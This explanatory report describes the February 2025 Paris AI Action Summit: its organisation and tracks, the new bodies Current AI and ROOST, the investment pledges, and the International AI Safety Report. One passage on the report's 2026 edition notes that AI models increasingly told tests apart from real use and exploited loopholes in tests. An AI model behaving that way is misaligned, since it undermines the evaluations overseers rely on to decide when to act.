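# The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025: organisation, themes and outcomes

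## Who organised the summit and what its five tracks set out to do

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that France hosted at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It followed two earlier summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 29 governments mainly discussed catastrophic risks and how to reduce them. South Korea hosted the second, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024, where governments adopted the *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, whose title already included innovation and wide access alongside safety.

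The summit series had already dropped "safety" from its name before France added "action". Anne Bouverot, who ran the French preparations, told deputies on 5 February 2025 that the organisers wanted to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. She said they also had an economic aim, to raise the international standing of France and Europe in AI. Her remarks are recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). The headline of Gulf Today's *France pitches AI summit as wake-up call for Europe* (2025) reflected a similar aim. Three months after the event, the French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) stated more directly that France had tried to widen the discussion beyond risks.

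### How France prepared the summit

Soon after the Bletchley Park summit, President Emmanuel Macron decided to hold a summit, and in March 2024 he put Bouverot in charge as his special envoy. She is an engineer by training who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading Paris university. According to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association, she had just co-chaired the national commission that drew up proposals for France's AI policy.

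Nearly all the detail on what happened next comes from the organisers, mainly from the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. These documents are good evidence of what France intended and whom it invited, but they cannot show whether anyone's advice changed a decision, and most predate the results.

The summit's organisation had three levels. Bouverot and five thematic envoys coordinated the work. A secretariat handled logistics and communication, and the foreign ministry's role was to bring in other ministries. A steering committee of governments, international institutions, academics, companies and civil society met five times and set general guidelines. Below it, five contact groups, one for each track, met regularly from summer 2024 and were responsible for developing the summit's outcomes. The envoys also travelled to gather recommendations, and more than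 500 organisations attended five meetings for civil society.

India sat on the steering committee and in all five contact groups, and it co-chaired the group on global governance. The European Commission and EU member states also took part in the steering committee and contact groups.

Official figures for participation differ. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a web page dated 22 January 2025, gives some 30 countries and institutions on the steering committee and more than 800 participants in the contact groups. The press kit gives some 40 and more than 700. IEU Monitoring (2025) published the kit's text under the date of 7 February, so the committee may have grown in between. The figure of 800 is less clear, because the ministry revised its page in March 2026 and other official documents use the same number for different groups. In the press kit, 800 is the number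 of companies and civil society organisations that the organisers consulted. In the ministry's memo of May 2025, it is the number of researchers, entrepreneurs and creators who contributed at about 100 events around the world. The evidence supports only "several hundred" for the contact groups.

Bouverot called the summit "unprecedented in its inclusiveness", but the French trade union confederation CGT (2025) disagreed. Although the organisers had asked it for a written contribution, the CGT regretted that, outside an existing committee for social dialogue, nobody had formally invited French, European or international unions to help build the summit, especially its track on work. The press kit lists "international social partners", meaning unions and employers' bodies, among those involved in that track. Both accounts can be true if the unions only commented on plans that others had drawn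 up.

### The five tracks

Each track had its own envoy and its own circle of participants. The figures below are the organisers' own, from the press kit.

| Track | Envoy | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A contact group of more than 200 people, which had met three times |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, unions and employers' bodies, academia and business |
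| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries, for the work on sustainable AI |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, the European Commission, international organisations, some 50 civil society groups and around 30 companies |
| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | 70 partners, including states, international organisations, businesses and civil society |

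The organisers used the term "public interest AI" for AI resources that serve society and that many people can share, such as open datasets, models and tools. Tisné's group worried that a few private companies were making most of the progress, which widened the gap between those who control AI and those who only use it, and left many countries with no leverage over a critical technology. Projects on problems such as cancer also suffered from scarce data and scattered effort. The group proposed a global platform to incubate shared resources, and this platform became the foundation Current AI.

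The track on innovation and culture had the most mixed aims. Varza's group wanted organisations to adopt AI faster, but also to reaffirm copyright, secure payment for creators and support reliable journalism. The track also covered sustainability. The organisers called AI's energy use "untenable" and cited forecasts that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. In response, they sought commitments on low-carbon power, research into environmental impact and new standards, and the Coalition for Sustainable AI grew out of this work.

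Poupard's group on trust built on the Bletchley Park summit, which had set in motion the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI risks. The group wanted to add open technical tools and common standards so that countries would not end up with incompatible rules. Its agenda covered cybersecurity, malicious use, information manipulation, discrimination and a review of the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made.

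De Courcelles's group on work wanted better measurement of how AI was changing jobs and working methods, because nobody was measuring the effects in a way that allowed comparison between countries. It also wanted commitments from employers, which led to the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025). The pledge's preamble draws on work already under way in the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its signatories included over 70 employers, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). They committed to collective bargaining, consultation of unions, training, and better labour standards in the AI supply chain.

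Verdier's group worked on governance, where many initiatives already existed. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, told the deputies that there were more than 300. The organisers counted only seven countries that took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 that took part in none. France wanted to coordinate the existing initiatives rather than replace them with one body, and to carry forward the Global Digital Compact, the framework for digital cooperation that United Nations members had agreed in September 2024.

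### The network of observatories on AI and work

The plan for better measurement was to connect existing observatories. Germany had one, for example, and *L'IA et l'avenir du travail* (2025), the programme of a French Ministry of Labour event that February, listed a senior German labour ministry official to present it. The summit then launched the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. The Paris Statement, the joint declaration of 11 February, also backed the idea. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories recognised a need for more shared knowledge of AI's effects on the job market.

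Kumar (2026), in *AI@Work Labs*, describes the network as a voluntary platform for publicly funded observatories, private partners and non-profit organisations. Its members are to monitor AI and algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, supervise or assess people's work. They aim to coordinate national and regional observatories better, align their methods so that results can be compared, and narrow the digital divide. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, operates the network with the OECD. In a presentation, the ILO (2025) named the French government as a third co-leader. Australia also joined the network, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

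The network also includes a smaller group, the AI@Work Labs. The observatories mostly produce statistics and policy analysis, whereas the labs study particular workplaces and pay special attention to employees who are not managers. Five labs, from France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Poland, founded the group. Their first annual report, which Kumar wrote, consists mainly of a literature review and a survey of the labs themselves. It prepares for research and does not yet include new measurements of how AI affects jobs.

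On 11 February 2026 the French Ministry of Labour held an anniversary conference. Its programme, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), included a session on the network's first year, with an ILO official and speakers from Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Brazil and France. The programme shows that government speakers were due to take part, but not what they had found. Whether the network's members have aligned their methods, which is the hard part, remains unclear. Force Ouvrière, one of the unions that spoke at the conference, was still waiting for more. Its *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, subtitled "enfin des actes ?" ("action at last?"), calls for concrete measures for workers.

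### The governance group's statement

The governance group finished with a text by its two co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months. That makes 52 members. The press kit gives a figure of 70 partners, which may include people the group only consulted.

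The group set out to agree on what AI governance needs to cover before anyone designed a framework for it. It did not try to write rules, and its members accepted from the outset that governance could take forms other than regulation, including codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, shared good practice and open standards.

The group's map of the field begins with five principles that closely follow those the OECD had already adopted: inclusive and sustainable growth; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The group then added newer concerns, among them linguistic and cultural diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI resources. It considered public infrastructure, open standards and the spread of skills just as important for good collective governance as texts or commitments. It also wanted governments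 to anticipate AI's social consequences, such as its effects on work.

Singh and Verdier write that the group had important "albeit inconclusive" exchanges on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together and how to fit national or regional preferences within international law. They concede that the group never properly debated whether the world needs a designed system of AI governance at all, though they think it does.

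The group also compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, called the AI Governance Framework, based on what each organisation declared about its own work. The rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify those declarations, so they did not publish the review and shared it only with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the UN officials working on the Global Digital Compact. The decision was candid, but it deprived outsiders of the group's most useful work. The public received a list of topics that most governments could accept, which left open the choices on which they differ.

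### The public consultation

The civic platform Make.org and four partners, including the French National Digital Council and the research group The Future Society, ran an online consultation from 16 September to 4 November 2024. The report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), takes its title from the question they asked participants. The 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes.

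Participants could vote for a proposal, vote against it, or cast a neutral vote. The analysts accepted 502 proposals as valid. They placed a proposal in the consensus zone if more than 60% of its votes were in favour, and classed it as controversial if less than 60% were in favour and more than 15% were against. They then removed borderline cases and grouped similar proposals, which left 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

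Many of the popular ideas were about controlling or limiting AI. The largest cluster contained 34 proposals to monitor AI's expansion and keep humans in charge, and another 27 proposals were to restrict AI to particular uses and sectors. Participants also backed common global ethics rules, training in responsible use and action against AI-generated false news. They were divided over AI in school curricula, its use to guide public policy, free access for everyone and a complete ban.

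These people chose to take part, so the results reflect their views and not those of the public, in France or elsewhere. People who already care about AI, whether for or against it, are the most likely to answer such a call. Each submitted proposal also received only about 210 votes on average. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be nearly seven percentage points, enough to move many proposals across a 60% line, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

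The pattern also fits poorly with the organisers' wish for faster adoption. The results were to go to the contact groups. In its May 2025 memo, the French Foreign Ministry cited the 11,000 citizens as contributors to the summit but did not name any decision their votes had changed.

### AI Action Week

The summit concluded AI Action Week, which ran from 6 to 11 February. The week opened with two days of science at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, an engineering university on the city's outskirts, where the organisers had invited leading researchers, including Nobel laureates, to discuss AI, science and society. The weekend of 8 and 9 February was devoted to culture, with public events at the national library and the Conciergerie, a medieval palace. Artists showed work made with AI, and the French Ministry of Culture promised in *Madame Rachida Dati, ministre de la Culture, annonce le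 week-end culturel* that France would press the issue of authors' rights internationally. Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum with 44 members, met alongside the summit, and seven more states expressed interest in joining.

On 10 February the Grand Palais hosted a forum of talks, round tables and demonstrations for governments, companies, researchers, artists and campaigners. The programme included two sets of projects. The Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit organisation, had selected some 50 public interest projects from around the world that addressed the UN's development goals. A French government jury had picked 35 "AI Convergence" challenges from over 100 applications. Some of these had produced results by February, and one team was about to release some 75,000 images of cells as open data for diagnosing blood diseases. *France 2030* (2025), a French government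 press release, invited readers to discover the results of all 35 challenges, but it listed several as still launching or yet to launch.

In *AI Action Summit*, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces invited the press to a separate defence event at the École Militaire that afternoon. Macron was to host leaders and a few prominent figures in AI at the Élysée Palace in the evening.

Heads of state and government held their plenary at the Grand Palais on 11 February, with guests from companies, civil society and international organisations. Station F, a large campus for start-ups, hosted the Business Day. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) advertised it as a showcase for practical applications, with French start-ups featured prominently. Other official side events covered democracy, at the École normale supérieure, and the environment, at the ecology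 ministry. The organisers also planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts would work through several crises involving AI systems.

The foreign ministry later counted 28 heads of state and government, 468 business leaders and 500 representatives of civil society organisations at the summit. The Business Day drew 4,200 people.

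## The new bodies and investment pledges, and what came of them

The summit also produced new organisations and very large promises of money. Journalists could report the promises the same day, but results took a year or more to appear. A commitment is a promise of money or action, while delivery means that the money has reached a project or the work is finished. The totals announced on launch day are commitments, though they are easy to mistake for spending.

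### Current AI's purpose and backers

Current AI is a non-profit partnership that funds and builds public interest AI. Martin Tisné, the envoy who led the summit's public interest track, founded it. The partners announced it on 11 February 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), describes a $400 million investment from the French government, the AI Collaborative, other governments, foundations and companies.

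Tisné was chief executive of the AI Collaborative, which is part of the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar (Kahn, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, 2025). A year later he was also chairing Current AI (Digital Watch, *Inclusive AI*, 2026). He had led the discussions that proposed the body, run one of its main funders and then taken charge of its board. This probably helped France to have an organisation ready to launch on the day, but it also gave one person a lot of influence.

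Current AI has three areas of work:

- **Data:** wider access to valuable datasets, for instance in health, education and the media.
- **Openness:** open standards and tools that other people can adapt.
- **Accountability:** transparency, audits of AI systems and public involvement.

Tisné told Kahn that the main obstacle to public goods in AI was a shortage of data, not computing power. Much of the most useful data is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it and could create more, as long as they protected people's privacy. He also favoured small models for particular tasks, which use less energy and are easier to keep from amplifying bias.

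The core partners listed in the launch release were the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and three American foundations (Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern). The country partners were France, Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The release listed Hugging Face, Instacart, Sakana AI, the French start-up Pleias and the Norrsken Foundation as "supporters", which Kahn took to mean that they had promised less money. Eleven industry figures, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, also backed the project.

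The release gives no amount for any individual partner. The eight governments other than France promised to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest, but that support does not necessarily include money.

### How much of the $400 million came from France

France promised about a quarter of the $400 million, which was a joint sum from the start, although some accounts wrongly credit France with all of it. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, published in July 2026, puts the French contribution at €100 million, while other reports give $100 million. The two figures differ by only about $3 million at the February 2025 exchange rate of about $1.03 to the euro.

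The partners also set a much larger target, which the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* gives as $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026, 17 months after the launch, The Next Web reported total commitments of just over $400 million. More than a quarter of the five years had passed, and Current AI had commitments for about 16% of its target. The reported total had hardly grown since the first day, though the target remained possible because large donors often give in bursts.

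### What Current AI has done since

Current AI spent most of its first year setting itself up. It named an interim committee in May 2025 and advertised for its first chief executive in July (Current AI, 2025). Ayah Bdeir took the post in January 2026. She had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and had earlier founded littleBits, which made electronics kits for education.

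Its first product appeared weeks later. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit, demonstrated a handheld device that runs AI without an internet connection. The device, called Suno Sutra, works in 22 Indian languages. In the demonstration that Digital Watch transcribed, a user photographed an object and asked about it aloud. The device then worked through these steps:

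1. A speech recognition model turned the question into text.
2. A translation model put the text into English.
3. A large language model answered in English, using the photograph.
4. The translation model put the answer back into the user's language, and a speech model read it aloud.

The engineers compressed all of these models to fit on one small computer, and a Bhashini manager said that this had not reduced their accuracy. The team built the prototype in about six weeks. It correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table, which is encouraging but far from a test with farmers or blind users in all 22 languages. The reasoning still takes place in English, which is a weakness in a project about linguistic diversity, because any translation mistake carries through to the answer. Current AI and Bhashini released the design as open source and invited developers to improve on it, with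 $110,000 in funding from Bhashini.

In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built in seven weeks. It uses Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre developed and published along with its training data. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of openly available models. EPFL is one of the two universities, so it has an interest in the project's success.

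The chatbot, Alpha Chat, avoids presenting itself as a person and does not try to keep people talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and which tools the system calls, and they can delete all their data with one click. Alpha Chat is the first stage of a 12-month project called AI Potluck, which aims to build an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source parts, according to its website, *AI built and owned by the public*.

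Current AI also published the "Gap Map", a survey of the parts that already exist. In a blog post of 3 July, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that it covered 421 products in detail, including 85 models and 50 datasets, and that another 24,400 items had yet to be researched. He was more interested in the underlying data than in the map itself, because Current AI had released the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

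The first grants came in June 2026. The Next Web reported $3.2 million for four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon, including Masakhane, which develops language technology for African languages. The funded projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data within their own territory, and tools for auditing AI systems.

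These grants equal 0.8% of the $400 million in commitments. Current AI has spent more than this, because it also pays staff and builds products itself, and the grant figure excludes the device and the chatbot. It may also have received much less than $400 million, since donors commonly pay in instalments. Accounts of money received and spent would give a far better measure than the grants do.

Bdeir denied that the small sum was a failing, saying, "Scale is not always the measure." She has a point about language datasets, where a modest grant can pay for work that no company would do. Her defence is weaker for a public alternative to commercial AI, because she argued in New Delhi that the leading companies were so large that an alternative would need comparable ambition.

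### ROOST and its safety tools

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, gives online platforms free software for finding and removing harmful material, especially material that endangers children. Common Crawl's *Opening the Gates to Online Safety* (2025) reported that technology companies and foundations launched it at the summit. Large platforms build such tools for themselves, but small ones often cannot afford to. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reports that platforms, including large ones, had laid off many safety workers since 2023.

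ROOST's listed founding partners are OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Knight and McGovern foundations, the AI Collaborative and the Project Liberty Institute. No government is among them. ROOST started with about $27 million for its first four years, a small fraction of Current AI's commitments, and gained more publicity than money from the summit.

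ROOST's two main products, Osprey and Coop, both grew out of existing software. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, built Osprey and donated it, and ROOST developed Coop from technology it bought from a company called Cove, according to ROOST's project roadmap.

A small chat service could use them together. Osprey checks activity against rules the staff have written. A rule might flag any new account that sends the same link to dozens of strangers. Osprey can act at once on clear cases, and staff can use it to investigate the rest.

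Coop, a tool for human review, sorts reported material into queues and offers reviewers the actions that the service's policies allow. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* explains that Coop can show images in grey or blurred and mute videos by default, because people who look at abusive material all day need some protection from it. Each reviewer can adjust these settings.

Coop also works with a tool from Meta that computes a short digital fingerprint, or "hash", for each file and checks it against a list of fingerprints of known harmful files. The service can therefore find a known abuse image without keeping a copy of it for comparison. This method cannot catch new material, including newly made AI images. For that, a service needs human reviewers or a classifier, a model that estimates whether content is harmful. Mistral AI has released a classifier called Shieldstral, which has joined ROOST's collection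 of open models, according to news that appears alongside ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*.

ROOST has released its tools at a steady pace. In July 2025, the Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* quoted the social network Bluesky as planning to adopt Osprey. ROOST released an early version of Osprey that October, and its *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reported that the software was handling more than 50 million events a day in live use at platforms such as Bluesky. ROOST (2025) listed wider adoption of Osprey and a fuller version of Coop among its priorities for 2026. It released Coop 1.0 in June 2026, and its *Coop 1.0* describes the software as free child-safety infrastructure for platforms of any size. ROOST has since updated Osprey again.

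Of the new bodies, ROOST has the clearest evidence of use, though that evidence comes from ROOST itself. The figure of 50 million events a day shows that the software can handle a busy network, but not how much abuse it prevents. To measure that, ROOST or its users would have to compare results on a platform before and after adoption, and count the innocent posts that the rules caught by mistake.

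### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

The Coalition for Sustainable AI asks much less of its participants. France started it with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that deals with digital technology and its technical standards. At launch the coalition included 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 companies.

The Coalition for Sustainable AI calls its governments and international organisations "supporters", and its companies, associations and research institutions "members". An organisation joins by endorsing a page-long "shared vision" and filling in an online form. The vision supports using AI to protect the climate and nature. It also calls for public reporting by companies, research into models that need less computing, standard ways to measure AI's environmental impact, and assessments of a system's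 whole life, from mining the metals in its chips to disposing of the hardware.

Participants take on no legal or financial obligation, and they need not publish or cut their energy use. The coalition does not plan to create working groups or start projects. A small secretariat, which France, UNEP and the ITU were to support, lists projects that participants run themselves and draws governments' attention to them at climate conferences and later AI summits. Participants do not have to endorse the listed projects.

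These terms help explain how the coalition attracted so many participants so quickly. They also make the number of participants a poor measure of its effect, because a company could join and still announce a new gas-powered data centre without breaking any promise.

Its first projects include a paper on technical ways to reduce AI's footprint, a plan for international standards, and a competition for energy-efficient models, organised by Hugging Face and the French volunteer group Data for Good. UNEP and the international scientific panel on biodiversity were to join a group on using generative AI to make long environmental reports easier to consult. Most of these are papers, lists and meetings. They could still matter if companies adopt the standards, because nobody can compare two models' energy use until their developers measure it the same way.

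### The energy observatory

The most substantial item on the coalition's list was an observatory on AI, data centres and energy at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that collects energy statistics. The agency launched its Energy and AI Observatory in April 2025, along with a major report on the subject. The observatory publishes data on how much electricity data centres use and examples of how the energy sector uses AI.

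The IEA estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption, and projected that this would more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The summit's organisers had cited a much steeper forecast, but it covered only AI, which accounted for part of data centres' work. A regular public source should make such figures harder to confuse, but it depends on companies to disclose how much electricity their data centres use, which the coalition does not oblige them to do.

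### The investment pledges

The sums for data centres were far larger than those for the new bodies. On the eve of the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France over the following years, about 280 times the initial commitments to Current AI. Two European announcements followed, and their totals overlap.

| Pledge | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
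| France | €109 billion | €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus, and €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors | €150 billion | Money that private investors said they had set aside for AI in Europe over five years |
| InvestAI, a European Commission programme | €200 billion | The same €150 billion and a further €50 billion from the EU, with a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres |

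The three pledges together come to between €200 billion and €309 billion. Adding up the three rows gives €459 billion, but this counts the companies' €150 billion twice, because it is already part of InvestAI's €200 billion. The French total may also overlap with InvestAI, since an investor could count the same French data centre towards both, and the range reflects this uncertainty.

Some of the money was not new, since the Commission planned to take its initial contribution from existing EU programmes. The French total is also inexact, because the range given for the Emirati pledge alone leaves €20 billion uncertain. The Emirates and Brookfield together account for between 46% and 64% of the French total, so it depends heavily on two investors.

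Data centres take years to plan and connect to the grid, so little of this money could have produced working ones by the end of 2026. The Emirati project, for example, a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, was not due to open until 2028. The Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral AI and the chip designer Nvidia presented the plans in May 2025 and expected to start building in the second half of 2026.

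The EU's "gigafactories", computing centres meant to hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, were at an earlier stage. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. That is strong demand for a few subsidised projects, but the expressions of interest were not binding.

### Data centres and the climate

The investment pledges were hard to reconcile with the summit's environmental aims. Macron announced the €109 billion, much of it for data centres, the evening before the summit opened. On the first day, Bouverot told participants that AI's current path was "unsustainable".

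France replied that its electricity is low-carbon. Nuclear plants produce about two-thirds of it, and the country's net electricity exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. Macron contrasted this with American enthusiasm for drilling, saying that companies in France only had to plug in.

The argument is sound for emissions from French data centres. A campus drawing one gigawatt all year would use just under nine terawatt-hours, about a tenth of the 2024 surplus. A computer in France causes far lower emissions than the same computer on a grid that burns coal or gas, so France is a good place for a data centre that a company would build somewhere anyway.

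But neighbouring countries bought the surplus, and some of it replaced power from their own gas and coal plants. A new data centre in France leaves less electricity for this, unless France also generates more. Nuclear power also does not address the mining, water use and electronic waste that the coalition names as problems in its vision. And Bouverot was speaking about AI worldwide, and most data centres run on grids that use much more fossil fuel than France's.

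## The International AI Safety Report and the dispute over the place of safety

The summit's trust track continued a scientific project from the Bletchley Park summit. The governments there wanted a shared account of what the most advanced AI could do and what harm it might cause. Britain, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to lead the work. His team took an interim version to the Seoul summit in May 2024. Bengio's full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks.

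### Who wrote it and who could object

The safety report had 96 contributors. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. China nominated Yi Zeng, an academic at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated an official from its Department of Commerce. Bengio appointed the writers.

Under the procedure in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio and the secretariat had to seek consensus among the panel members, and if they could not find it, Bengio decided. Members who still disagreed could ask for a footnote or an appendix with their view. The rules also barred the writers from recommending policies.

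Officials sat on the report's panel, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu reviewed drafts. They could comment but had no veto. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government web page that accompanied the release, went a little far in saying that neither industry nor governments had influenced the content. The UN's climate panel, an obvious model for the project, has governments approve its summaries line by line. Bengio's method protected the writers' independence, but no government had endorsed the findings, so none had to explain in Paris why it was setting them aside.

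### Three groups of risk

Malicious use includes fraud, fake images, cyberattacks and weapons. When tested on drawing up plans for producing biological weapons, one AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. One company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". Turning a plan into a weapon still takes skill and resources that a chatbot cannot supply, and much of the relevant research is classified.

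Malfunctions cause unintended harm through false answers, bias or, in the extreme case, a loss of human control over AI systems. The International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that AI at the time was not capable of causing such a loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years, with some calling it implausible and others likely.

Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and include lost jobs, environmental damage and dependence on a few suppliers. The International AI Safety Report found that research and development was concentrated in a few Western countries and China, largely because most poorer countries had much less access to computing power. Martin Tisné's group on public interest AI had started from almost the same worry.

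### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report's main message to governments was that they face an "evidence dilemma" over when to act. If they act early, on thin evidence, they may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may leave them unprepared or make prevention impossible.

Companies and governments were working on a partial solution, which was to decide in advance what evidence would trigger action. For example, a developer might commit to adding safeguards if a model passes a test of weapons knowledge. A stricter version requires the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both depend on tests that accurately measure what a model can do.

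The International AI Safety Report is best read as a record of AI's abilities at the end of 2024, because it was already out of date when it was published. The report was completed on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced early results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had clearly beaten earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including one that he had thought out of reach until recently.

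### The 2026 edition

A "Key Update" to the report came out in October 2025, according to the entry *International AI Safety Report* in Kris Yotam's wiki, and a second edition followed on 3 February 2026. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is also dated, because the edition covers only evidence published before December 2025.

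Two of its findings bear on the evidence dilemma. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards before the evidence was conclusive, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models also more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests, which weakens any plan that relies on a test result to trigger action.

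The second edition is also narrower, concentrating on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and dropping bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It still covers jobs and adds effects on people's ability to make their own decisions. The United States no longer appears in its list of countries that nominated panel members.

### How the report reached Paris

France had promised the safety report a place in the discussions. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and her British counterpart signed a foreword saying that the report laid the foundation for the summit's talks. The British government later recorded that the report "was presented" at the summit, but the presentations that can be traced took place at events around the summit.

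Bengio spoke at the École normale supérieure on 6 February. According to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), he called for heavier international regulation and said he feared that humanity could disappear within ten years. These views were his own and went well beyond the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no policy. Renaissance Numérique's *AI evaluation and learning from high stakes industries and technologies* also lists a ten-minute slot for him at a discussion of AI evaluation, before a panel with speakers from Microsoft, the OECD and Singapore.

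Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, said in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris and "that didn't happen". In its account of the summit, the ITU called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with an event that "looked to tools not rules". ROOST's free software is one example of these tools.

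The AI Action Summit's main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or Paris Statement, also contains no measures based on the report's findings. It covers only civil uses of AI and has only a short passage on safety.

### The companies' promises from Seoul

The Paris summit was also a deadline under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that sixteen companies had made to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the companies agreed to have testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

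Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, setting out the threshold at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. If a company could not stay below it, it would "not develop or deploy" the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies said they would consult governments and others on the thresholds, but Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* makes clear that each would judge for itself what was intolerable.

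By February 2025 the number of signatories had grown to 20, a figure the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also gives. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the signatories' frameworks. The table, from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the position some time after the summit.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
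| Something more limited | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The six companies in the last row had therefore published nothing by the Paris deadline either. Some had the excuse of signing late, since the British government was still adding signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. Mistral AI, the host country's best-known developer, had no such excuse because it was one of the original sixteen signatories.

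Anthropic had released its framework in September 2023, while several other companies published theirs only around the time of the summit. Publishing a framework did not by itself fulfil the whole promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reported on 19 February that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise. Although the trust track had planned to review the promises, the public assessments came from two non-profits.

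Chinese participation was weak from the start, with Zhipu the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Chinese firms had since made very similar promises at home, and hoped that Paris would bring the two sets of promises closer together. All three Chinese companies on METR's list are in the bottom row.

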